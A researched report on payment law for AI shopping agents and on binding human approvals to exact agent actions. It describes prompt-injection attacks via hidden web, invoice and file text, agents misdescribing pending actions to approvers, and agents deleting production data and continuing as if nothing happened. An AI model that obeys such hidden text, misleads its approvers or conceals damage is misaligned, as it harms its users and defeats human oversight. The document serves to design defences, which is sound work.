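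Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) need no fresh authentication, so firms have an incentive to classify agents' purchases as MITs. PSD2 does not define MITs, which leaves firms room to do this. The PSR would define them, and Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent's purchase does not meet the definition.

He bases his argument on Articles 3(67) and 91. The test is who triggers the payment, and a payer who says "buy me this" has triggered it. The definition also requires the payer to give the payee a mandate under an agreement between them, whereas a customer using an agent typically gives the mandate to the agent. Article 91(2) lifts the authentication requirement only if the payment happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". A standing mandate to the merchant itself would still qualify.

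A firm also cannot settle the matter by labelling the payment. A 3-D Secure request can carry a value meaning "other payment", which a firm might use for an agent's purchase, but Berryman points out that this value only records what the sender calls the payment.

The recitals, which guide the reading of a law but can't override its articles, support Berryman's reading of the articles he quotes. Recital 109 of the Council's text uses the same words about interaction and involvement, and limits the exclusion to payments initiated "by the payee only". In the Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), recital 13a of the companion directive, PSD3, similarly distinguishes payments initiated "by the payer or on his/her behalf" from those initiated by the payee. An agent that buys shoes at a customer's request is acting on her behalf.

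Ashurst is more permissive and lists merchant-initiated transactions among the routes some agent purchases could use. It was writing about the existing rules, which leave more room for argument. Its view is also compatible with Berryman's when the customer has given the mandate to the shop.

A better objection is that "buy these shoes if they drop below EUR 90" differs from "buy me this". A customer could give the first instruction on Monday and be asleep on Thursday when a price cut triggers the purchase. If an instruction given days earlier counted as involvement, a gym member would be involved in every monthly charge because she agreed to them when she joined, and no payment would be merchant-initiated. So involvement probably means taking part at the time of the payment, which the sleeping customer did not do.

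That answers only one of Berryman's points. The buyer's agent, not the shop, still placed the order, and the shop still has no mandate from her. His conclusion therefore seems right for an agent that works for the buyer.

If she types the same sentence into the shop's own shopping assistant, and the shop takes a properly authenticated mandate from her, the shop can probably charge her on Thursday without asking again. The independent agent has to wake her up to approve the purchase, even though the two purchases look alike to her. The rule would therefore give shops' own assistants an advantage over agents that compare shops, which may be worse for customers.

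### Did she consent to this purchase?

Even when nobody has to authenticate, the customer must still have consented to the payment, and lawyers disagree about whether Monday's instruction is enough.

The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks a customer can authorise payments made by an AI agent. PSD2 allows consent to a series of payments, so a contract between the customer and her payment provider could let the agent make payments that meet the criteria in her request. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, is more doubtful. A user who gives an agent a budget of GBP 100 a month is not specifically authorising any individual payment, so it is less clear which payments are unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators may divide authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission to act within set limits.

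Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) finds no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent's acts are those of a legal person such as a company. In that case, the ordinary law of agency applies.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. If the agent is a tool through which the customer expresses her own consent, it needs no legal authority, just as a standing order doesn't. It is harder to work out what she consented to, because a sentence typed into a chat window may leave a lot open, such as whether "below EUR 90" includes delivery or whether a returned pair would be acceptable.

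Ashurst raises a more practical obstacle, which is that consent must take the form the customer agreed with her own payment provider. Telling a shop or an AI company that the agent could use her card may therefore not be enough. If her bank has never agreed to accept instructions through the agent, the whole EUR 84 payment might be unauthorised, and the bank would have to refund it even though she got the shoes she wanted. This gives banks good reason either to sign agreements with agent providers or to reject payments made by their agents.

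The law firms also differ on who is liable when the agent makes a mistake. In Taylor Wessing's view, if the agent misreads a page and buys a product that doesn't meet all the customer's criteria, the payment is generally unauthorised, and the provider that enabled the customer to use the agent is liable. Ashurst considers it unclear who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its mandate or misinterprets an instruction.

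Taylor Wessing's rule is attractive when an agent pays EUR 110, but taken literally it would also make the bank pay for shoes in the wrong colour. The bank normally doesn't see the colour or the request. It would be fairer to hold the bank responsible only for limits it has received and can check, such as the price and the shop, and leave disputes about colour to the shop's returns policy or the agent's provider.

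A regulated payment firm also has to be involved in the purchase. According to Taylor Wessing, a company that only supplies the technology and never holds customers' money may not need a licence, but it has to work with a firm that has one. Ashurst asks whether an agent's operator would need authorisation as a payment initiation service if the agent starts bank transfers. Requiring authorisation would help the customer, because PSD2 forbids these services from changing the amount or the payee.

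### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Payment and technology companies are trying to give other parties a way to check the customer's instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, is built on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user and the shop have agreed.

If the user is present, the shop signs the basket, committing itself to the items and the price. The user reviews the basket and signs it on her own device. The two signatures fix the goods as well as the amount and the payee, while dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee.

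If she will be absent, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand that describes what she wants and sets conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. When the shoes drop to EUR 84, the agent presents the mandate to the shop and completes the purchase. A shop that doubts whether its product fits the description can ask her to confirm. The mandate limits the amount and the payee rather than fixing them, and the limit on the payee may be very loose if she hasn't named any shops.

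A third record, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the card issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present, which helps them judge the risk.

A limit is most useful when a simple program can check it. Any system can check that a price of EUR 84 is within a limit of EUR 90. Checking that the basket contains "these shoes" is also easy if the mandate includes a product number. If it contains only a description, another person or AI model has to decide whether the basket matches, and can be wrong or misled.

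A signed intent mandate also does not remove the EU requirement to authenticate. It is good evidence of what the customer wanted, but an authentication code that covers any shoe shop isn't specific to a payee. A purchase made in her absence would still need one of the legal routes above.

### The card schemes and EMVCo

Visa and Mastercard concentrate first on identifying the agent. According to Birch, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Directory help merchants tell verified agents from unknown bots. Identifying the agent does not by itself fix the amount or the payee.

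Mastercard allows only registered agents to pay, using tokens in place of card numbers. Freshfields describes card network schemes of this kind, in which each token serves a single purpose and the customer can set spending and usage controls on it. The customer's controls therefore determine how far the amount and payee are limited. Mastercard is also working on "Verifiable Intent", which aims to make every agent action traceable to the customer's explicit authorisation.

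EMVCo, the card industry body behind 3-D Secure, has proposed Intent Services, which would let the parties to a payment share what the consumer authorised. They could register, refer to, retrieve and manage this information before, during and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange it today. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and to flag payments that involve them.

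| Proposal | What it provides | Amount and payee at approval |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | A basket signed by the shop and the user | Both fixed |
| AP2, user absent | Conditions signed in advance | Limited by the conditions |
| Visa's protocol and directory | Proof of which agent is buying | Neither fixed nor limited by this alone |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Tokens for registered agents | Limited by the controls on the token |
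| EMVCo's Intent Services | A shared record of the instruction | Depends on what the record contains |

The issuer decides whether to pay, but the agent currently holds the EUR 90 limit. EMVCo's proposal could close this gap. If the issuer could retrieve the limit, it could refuse a charge of EUR 110 without trusting the agent's account of the request, and it would have the instruction available in a dispute. But a shared record helps only if somebody compares the payment with it, and a record that the agent wrote may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

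Birch welcomes the card schemes' work but thinks it solves only part of the problem. Registration shows that a network recognises the agent, but it doesn't provide portable, legally recognised proof of whom the agent acts for and what that person has authorised. He hopes Europe's public identity infrastructure can supply that proof. The PSR would be compatible with this, since recital 111 refers to payment providers' duty to accept the EU Digital Identity Wallet for strong customer authentication. The wallet would show who the customer is, but she would still have to state her limits for the agent somewhere.

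Customers may be less keen than the industry. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

### What a signed mandate can stop

If malware raises the limit in a signed mandate from EUR 90 to EUR 900, the signature no longer matches and the purchase fails. A mandate can also limit the harm from an agent that misbehaves. If hidden text on a web page causes the agent to try to buy a EUR 400 watch, the payment exceeds the EUR 90 limit, and the bank or the shop can refuse it.

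The second protection works only if a system that doesn't read the web page, such as the issuer's, compares the purchase with the mandate. An agent that has accepted the hidden text may also conclude that the watch complies with the mandate.

Attacks that stay within the mandate are a different matter:

| What goes wrong | If she signs the final basket | If she signs limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
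| A fake shop offers the shoes for EUR 84 | She may notice the name | The purchase passes unless she has named the shop |
| The agent buys the shoes twice | The second basket needs another signature | Both pass unless the mandate is single-use or caps the total |
| A page persuades the agent to pick a worse offer at EUR 89 | She may notice, if she knows the other prices | The purchase passes |
| The agent writes down the wrong shoes | She may notice in the basket | She may notice when she signs the limits |

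Fake shops are already a problem for shopping assistants. After the British footwear brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, its new owner took down the website, and fraudsters set up copies. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in answers to shopping queries, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the UK security think tank RUSI.

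In that case people still decided whether to buy. An agent with an intent mandate could have paid. The price would have been below the limit, the product would have matched the description, and every signature would have been genuine. The changed-invoice scam works the same way, except that when an agent pays, nobody looks at the payee.

### What regulators have said

The UK's FCA has been the most active of the regulators discussed here. Its board commissioned Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to review how AI could change retail financial services. The FCA expects AI to initiate transactions and execute decisions within agreed parameters. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review's report concludes that firms will need to know who authorised an agent and what authority it has. This requires separate digital identities for the person and the agent, but the UK does not yet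 define agent identity.

In October 2026 the FCA announced plans for a framework that would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

The FCA published more detailed expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. As summarised in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, even if another company supplied the AI. When a customer's agent contacts a firm, the firm should work out how to recognise it as an agent, which consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help.

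The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. This suggests that a bank may refuse such payments. Freshfields had asked in May whether the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, might oblige them to accommodate agents. Given the FCA's wording, a general obligation looks unlikely, at least for now.

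The FCA told technology companies that whether they need authorisation depends on what their agents do, even if they call themselves technology providers. Payment services, credit broking and financial advice are among the activities that may need a licence, and the FCA will intervene if firms offer regulated services without one.

*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers and has given firms examples of good and poor practice.

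None of this changes the payment rules. The FCA and HM Treasury are considering whether the rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. They could change them fairly easily, because the government already plans to let the FCA rewrite the authentication requirements.

The EU has less flexibility because the PSR is close to adoption and was drafted with other problems in mind. Ashurst found only one reference to AI in the drafts of PSD3, and it concerned fraud prevention. Osborne Clarke does not rule out later guidance or specific requirements from EU and national authorities. New technical standards under the PSR would be the natural place for them.

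### Who pays when an agent is deceived?

RUSI describes a hypothetical case in which a very small business lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below GBP 1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking on or approving anything.

British law offers two ways to get the money back, but neither clearly fits this case. The first is the refund for unauthorised payments. The bank can argue that the owner authorised this one, since she knowingly gave the agent the power to pay invoices and the law lets her consent in advance. The second is the reimbursement scheme for victims tricked into sending a transfer. Its rules define such a scam as one that manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer, and do not specify what happens when the fraudster deceives software.

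The first route probably depends on how the owner worded her permission. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details and wider discretion to choose whom to pay. If she gave only the narrower authority, she plainly did not allow the payment to the fraudster. The bank has a better case if she gave the wider discretion, though she can still argue that she never agreed to pay someone who hid instructions in an invoice.

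On the second route, it would be sensible to treat deceiving a person's agent as deceiving the person. The fraudster lied to get her money, and her loss is the same. If the rules don't cover her, she loses protection just because she used a tool that payment firms are promoting.

Under the PSR, her position would also be uncertain. The refund for bank impersonation would not apply, because the fraudster pretended to be a supplier. She might get her money back if her bank couldn't show that both banks had monitored the payment. The name check on euro transfers may not help, because any warning would go to the agent placing the order, and the hidden text may have told the agent to expect one. A bank could deal with this by refusing any agent's payment that fails the name check until the owner confirms it herself.

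Freshfields suggests that regulators might extend the British reimbursement rules to agents by analogy, but warns that the total cost to payment firms could be large because agents can pay quickly and on a large scale.

The concern about scale is justified because hidden text that fools one copy of an agent may fool many others, whereas a fraudster who deceives people has to work on each victim. Suppose 10,000 small businesses use the same agent, and a fraudster sends each one a GBP 900 invoice containing hidden text. If a fifth of the agents pay, he takes GBP 1.8 million in a morning, and each bank might see only a few dozen ordinary-looking payments.

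The company that built an agent is in the best position to stop it from acting on a false invoice, because the company can see the invoice and can fix the flaw for all its users at once. Yet the payment rules put the loss on banks or their customers. Under recital 120 of the Council's text, the PSR would make technical service providers liable if they fail to provide services needed for strong customer authentication, but only for damage to payees and payment providers, and only up to the amount of the transaction. This liability would not cover an agent that accepts a false invoice, because the authentication services have not failed.

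This leaves contracts, and Freshfields advises payment firms to consider using them to share the risk with agent developers. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* describes how relying on contracts could leave no one responsible. A single payment may involve an AI provider, an app, a wallet, a bank, a merchant and several data suppliers, and each may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary. The user expects someone to take responsibility, but every contract assigns it to another party.

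A reasonable solution would be for the bank to refund the customer first, then recover the money from the agent's provider if the agent was at fault. The customer would deal with only one firm, and the provider would have a reason to make its agent harder to fool. A bank can also negotiate repayment terms with a provider far more easily than a small business can. However, banks might block every agent whose provider won't accept those terms, including good agents from small developers. The FCA could reduce that risk by setting checks for agents and requiring banks to give a reason for refusing any agent that passes them.

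## Designing bound approvals for other agent actions

An AI agent that buys shoes goes through a bank to pay, but usually no bank is involved when an agent deletes files, emails a client or changes a program. Payment law also doesn't specify what a person's approval of those actions must cover. Developers can still use the method behind dynamic linking, but they have to decide which details matter, who checks them and what the person sees.

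In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) use dynamic linking as their template. In their view, an approval protects an agent's action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action the system then carries out.

### From a list of harms to a signed record

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to cut storage costs. The agent finds three database backups from early 2025 and asks to delete them. The developers of the approval system can handle this request in eight steps.

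1. List the changes that would do harm. The agent might delete a newer backup, add a fourth, or delete permanently when the engineer expected a recycle bin.
2. Choose the fields. As with payments, the approval should cover a detail if she would withdraw consent were it to change. She would object to losing a different backup, but not to a different order of deletion.
3. Write the fields in one fixed form, so that the same data always gives the same text.
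4. Display the record through software that the agent does not control, such as an app on her phone.
5. Sign the record. She touches the fingerprint sensor, and her phone signs a hash of the text.
6. Verify the signature at the service that performs the deletion.
7. Reject the request if anything in it differs from the signed record, or if the approval has expired or has already been used.
8. Log the record, the signature and the result somewhere the agent cannot edit.

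For the three backups, the first two steps might produce this list:

| Harmful change | Field that catches it |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes a different or an additional backup | The identifier of every target |
| Somebody overwrites a backup with newer data before the deletion | The version of every target |
| The deletion is permanent when she expected a recycle bin | Whether the deletion is permanent |
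| The agent uses the approval on another system | The service and the account |
| The agent uses the approval next month | The expiry time |
| The agent uses the approval twice | A random number, valid once |

The approval record then looks like this:

```
{
  "account": "shop-production",
  "action": "delete",
  "approval_id": "q7Zr2mV9xK4tB8nLw3YcHg",
  "approver": "engineer-4",
  "expires": "2026-12-07T10:15:00Z",
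  "permanent": true,
  "requested_by": "storage-agent",
  "service": "shop-storage",
  "targets": [
    {"id": "vol-1183", "label": "Backup, January 2025", "version": "3"},
    {"id": "vol-1207", "label": "Backup, February 2025", "version": "1"},
    {"id": "vol-1240", "label": "Backup, March 2025", "version": "1"}
  ]
}
```

The fields are in alphabetical order because the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published rule for writing data in one fixed form, requires it. The scheme also removes the line breaks and spaces between fields before the phone computes the hash. Kodathala and colleagues use this scheme, and so does Schrock (2026) in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Schrock requires a random number of at least 128 bits, which fills the 22 characters of the approval_id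 field.

The expiry time matters more for a deletion than for a payment, where the technical standards set no time limit on an approval. A backup that is spare on Monday may be the only good copy by Thursday, so fifteen minutes is a sensible limit.

Developers can use an existing format. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines structured requests for actions such as making a EUR 123.50 payment or accessing a particular file, and requires servers to refuse requests that contain unknown fields.

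### A target swapped after approval

The engineer reads the three entries on her phone and approves them. The agent then opens a file whose hidden instructions cause it to replace vol-1240 in the request with vol-1985, last night's backup. The storage service hashes the altered request and gets a value that begins with e07b. The engineer's signature covers a hash that begins with 9c41, so the service refuses the request and leaves the backup intact.

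The service could also keep the approved record and carry out only the action it describes, whatever the agent sends later. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that works this way and returns an error if the agent submits different details.

The check belongs at the storage service because an agent that has the storage password can bypass a check anywhere else. Schrock considers verification strongest when the system that performs the action does it, and weaker when a gateway between the agent and that system does it. If the storage service can't verify signatures, the gateway should hold the only password that permits deletion.

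Single-use approvals need care when an action has several parts. If the connection fails after two of three deletions, the agent should be able to finish the third without waking the engineer. The service can allow this by marking each target as done once it is deleted, so that the approval stays valid only for the remaining target.

### A live database described as an old backup

In another version of the story, the agent asks to delete vol-0007 and labels it "Backup, March 2025", but the volume is actually the live database that holds all the shop's orders. The phone shows the label exactly as it appears in the record. The engineer approves, the signature is genuine, the hashes match, and the storage service deletes the orders.

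Every check passed because nobody changed anything after the approval. In the changed-invoice scam, too, the identifier is accurate but the name beside it is false. Banks now compare the payee's name with the account holder's. Similarly, an approval service should look up vol-0007 in the storage system and write the description itself, for example "live database, last written at 10:02 today, 14 programs connected". It could also refuse to prepare a deletion request for any volume that a program is using, which would protect the orders even if the engineer didn't read the screen.

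Names in the storage system can be wrong too. If a colleague named the live database "old-backup", looking up its name would return the same misleading label. The time of the last write is harder to get wrong.

The agent's account of an action should influence the approver as little as possible. Kodathala and colleagues put it in a collapsed box marked as untrusted, below details that the gateway takes from the request. They tested this design with simulated approvers and attacks in which the agent lied about its action. An approver that compared the gateway's details with the task let 3% of the attacks through, against 54% when it saw only the agent's description. But an approver that believed the agent's description whenever it was shown let 54% through with or without the gateway's details. Removing the box cut that to 5%, which is a good argument for leaving it out when the agent asks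 to delete something.

An agent can name the wrong target even when it isn't under attack. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a working environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

### What existing tools bind

Many developers get their approval prompts from a runtime, the software that runs an agent and pauses it when it needs permission. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied the approval to the exact action, one did so partly, and four allowed somebody to change the action after approval. The three include the OpenAI Agents SDK, which stops if the action's details differ from those approved, and AutoGen's approval step for generated code, which runs exactly the code the person approved.

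In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier state of the agent's run let the same approval take effect twice. Deleting the same backups twice would do little harm, but sending an email or a payment twice could do more. The researchers judged that none of the ten runtimes produced a record that an outsider could verify.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the strongest outside design tested. Its approval covers the whole action, fails if any detail changes, and works only once. A language model's opinion cannot replace a required human approval. Google's AP2, which binds purchases through signed mandates, also rejected the attempts to change what the user had signed.

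Some commercial products move the approval to a phone. In Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization*, the agent's software asks for consent and the user gets a notification, which can include structured details such as a USD 50 payment to a named company. Those details are optional, but according to Auth0's *User authorization with CIBA*, a message of up to 64 characters is required. The message can fit the identifiers and dates of three backups, but not a list of 300 files. The request expires within five minutes.

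After the user approves, Auth0 gives the agent's software an access token. The storage service would still have to compare each deletion with the approved details, because the token is not the user's signature on those details. The requesting software also supplies the details, so an agent that controls that software can describe the live database falsely.

Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* allows longer prompts with tables and attachments, and returns the user's decision with a checksum to protect its integrity. If the checksum covers only the prompt and the decision, someone still has to check that the prompt matches the action.

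Two research designs go further. *SUDP* (2026) proposes a protocol that lets agents use a person's secrets. That person's device signs a permission for one specific operation. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a separate program writes the confirmation, and the agent needs a new confirmation if the action or its consequences change.

### How people answer agents' prompts

Even a perfectly bound approval depends on the engineer reading it, and the evidence on whether people read approvals is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, since most of them probably concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. A plan is easier to judge than a single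 command because it describes what the agent intends to achieve, and users see far fewer plans than prompts.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

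The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less to lose than the owner of a real project. Still, the result is far worse than in the 2008 bank simulation, and the fall over a session is what one would expect if habit is the main problem.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has made it the default in place of prompts for most users. Anthropic sells the product and does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that refused everything would score 100%. But the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and the automated check is probably the better choice for routine commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include deleting a company's backups.

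Better approval prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
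| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The improvement from the first display to the third came from giving people more information. The effect of the last step is less certain, because the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half the requests the volunteers saw were also unsafe, which would make anyone more suspicious than an engineer who hasn't seen an unsafe request all year. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take the engineer 55 minutes.

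Many real prompts are closer to the top of that table. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the script will do. In 80 reports, the actions had been approved automatically, often because the user had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them.

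Approval prompts can also misdescribe the action. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 disclosure by the security firm Checkmarx about agents that misstated pending actions to the people approving them. They also cite a 2026 report by Wiz Research, in which the approval dialog showed a different file from the one the action reached.

Using an AI model as the approver doesn't solve this if the model reads the same text. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models judge requests, including an email to the user's boss with a hidden copy to an attacker. The agent's description left out the copy, and all 15 models approved. When they saw the details the gateway took from the request, all 15 refused. The models caught 30% of all the attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the gateway's details. With the gateway's details, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because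 the test emails contained placeholder text that looked wrong.

### Code changes have no amount and payee

The amount and the payee reveal most of what can go wrong with a payment. Suppose the agent instead asks to change 400 lines of the shop's checkout program. A hash covers every character of the change, so binding the approval to it is no harder than it is for a payment. But the engineer has to work out what the code will do, and a single line might stop the shop from charging sales tax.

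Showing the approver more fields helps up to a point. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a simulated approver who saw only the payee and the amount let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for one who saw everything. The short display left out details such as the text of an email. With code, however, an approver can see the whole text and still miss the danger.

The best answer is to show effects that a computer has measured. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After the agent runs a command, the user sees which files it created, changed or deleted. For the checkout program, the team could run both versions on the same test orders and show the engineer that a EUR 60 order now comes to EUR 50. Her approval would cover the exact version that produced those results.

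Tests reveal only the problems somebody thought to test for, so a large code change still needs a person who can read it. People seem to want fairly little from the approval itself. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

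### Who takes the place of the bank

A bank is a good verifier because it holds the money, did not write the customer's software, and must usually refund her if it pays without her consent. An agent's approval prompt, however, often runs inside the same program as the agent, so hidden instructions that compromise the program may also compromise the approval.

For many actions, another company holds the thing at risk. A storage service can refuse to delete a backup, and an email provider can refuse to send a message, just as a bank can refuse to pay. But payment law doesn't require these companies to check an approval or to compensate anyone if they don't, so they lack the bank's motive to check. Large customers could ask for checks and compensation in their contracts.

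Bound approvals are harder to enforce on a personal laptop. A programming agent often has the same access to files as its user, so the operating system has to check the approvals. YoloFS runs at the operating-system level and does not let the agent accept its own changes.

Sending the approval to a separate device, such as a phone, makes sense when the agent's computer may be compromised or when somebody may later need a signature as evidence. Otherwise it may not be worth the trouble. Kodathala and colleagues found that using a phone added no measurable protection over a trustworthy prompt on the agent's own computer, but their experiments never let the attacker control that computer's screen, as banking malware does.

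### Agents ask too often

A customer might approve a few payments a day, while an agent can carry out hundreds of operations in one session. If the engineer had to sign each of them, she would soon approve them without reading them.

Payment law addressed a milder form of this problem with exemptions. For agents, the most useful criterion is whether somebody can undo the action. An agent could read ordinary project files freely, edit them in a holding area for one review at the end, and ask first only before permanently deleting something, sending something out or opening a secret. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer user decisions than the usual prompts, and the agents succeeded just as often.

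Exemptions from approval need counters, as they do for small payments, or an agent could split one large action into many small ones. The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues requires a fresh approval after five changes or USD 200 within ten minutes. It also allows only one open request per session and blocks the agent after three refusals, because an attacker may repeat a request until the person gives in. Even so, repeated requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver.

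People also write their own exemptions, and these are often too broad. Anthropic found that half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The closest parallel in payments is the list of trusted payees, which has no maximum amount but is limited to named payees.

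The exemption for low-risk payments is the hardest to copy. A bank may use it only while its fraud rate stays low, and agent providers have no comparable figure to report. Building one would be difficult because a provider that relied on its agents' own reports would miss most of the harm. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

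### Harmless steps that add up

On Monday the engineer lets the agent delete three old backups. On Tuesday she lets it switch off the nightly backup, which is expensive and seems to duplicate another service. On Wednesday she lets it remove the remaining backups because they are now out of date. She had a reason to approve each request, but together the approvals left the shop with no backups.

Small payments also add up, but a bank can track their total in euros, whereas agents' actions have no common unit. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. An approval bound to the recipient and the file name would not protect the user, because the recipient is right and the file name looks harmless.

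Checking the result of each action against a rule that the person set at the start would solve part of the problem. The shop could require that at least seven backups remain, one of them less than a day old. The storage service can check this before every deletion, so it would block the one on Wednesday even if the engineer had forgotten what happened on Monday.

For the invoices, the system has to track where the contents of each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the monitor was allowed to block actions, one agent completed 5% of the unsafe ones, down from 43%. This approach works only for harm that the user's instructions rule out. The user in the example had asked for totals only, but the engineer may never have thought to say how many backups she wanted to keep.

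### Losses that nobody refunds

If a bank pays a thief EUR 5,000, it can give the customer another EUR 5,000. PSD2's refund rules cover only payments, though, and nobody can refund the shop's orders. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. Compensation might cover the cost of editing it again, but it wouldn't get the programme on air on time.

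Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly restored.

The nearest substitute for a refund is the ability to undo. If the storage service keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 30 days before erasing them, the shop can restore the mislabelled live database after an hour offline, though it pays for another month of storage for the three real backups. YoloFS applies the same idea to files. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

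Asking for approval first is worth the interruption when an action can't be undone, such as disclosing a password or emailing a client. An agent's provider should also accept some liability for these actions by contract. Without that liability, the provider loses little when its approval prompts mislead users, whereas a bank that skips authentication usually pays for the fraud.

### Which payment practices carry over

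| Payment practice | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the approved details cancels the approval | Yes | A computer can compare two records whatever the action is |
| Each approval works once | Yes | A repeated email or software release can do as much harm as a repeated payment |
| The approval covers the amount and the payee | With changes | Each kind of action needs its own list of fields |
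| The payer sees what she is approving | With changes | The description must come from the target system, and code needs measured effects as well |
| The bank checks the code before it pays | With changes | The service that holds the data can do this, but a laptop needs help from its operating system |
| The bank checks the payee's name against the account | With changes | The approval service can look up what a target really is |
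| The payer approves a maximum | With changes | A limit works for costs and quantities, but not for the choice of database |
| One code covers a batch | With changes | The record can list every item, but reviewing the combined result is easier than reading a long list |
| Small payments need no fresh approval | With changes | Harm has no common unit like the euro, so the test should be whether somebody can undo the action |
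| The payer can list trusted payees | With changes | A standing permission for an agent also needs limits on what it may do, how often and for how long |
| A provider with little fraud may skip checks | Not yet | Agent providers have no comparable measure of harm |
| The provider refunds unauthorised payments | No | Money can replace money, but not deleted or leaked data, and payment law doesn't cover these losses |
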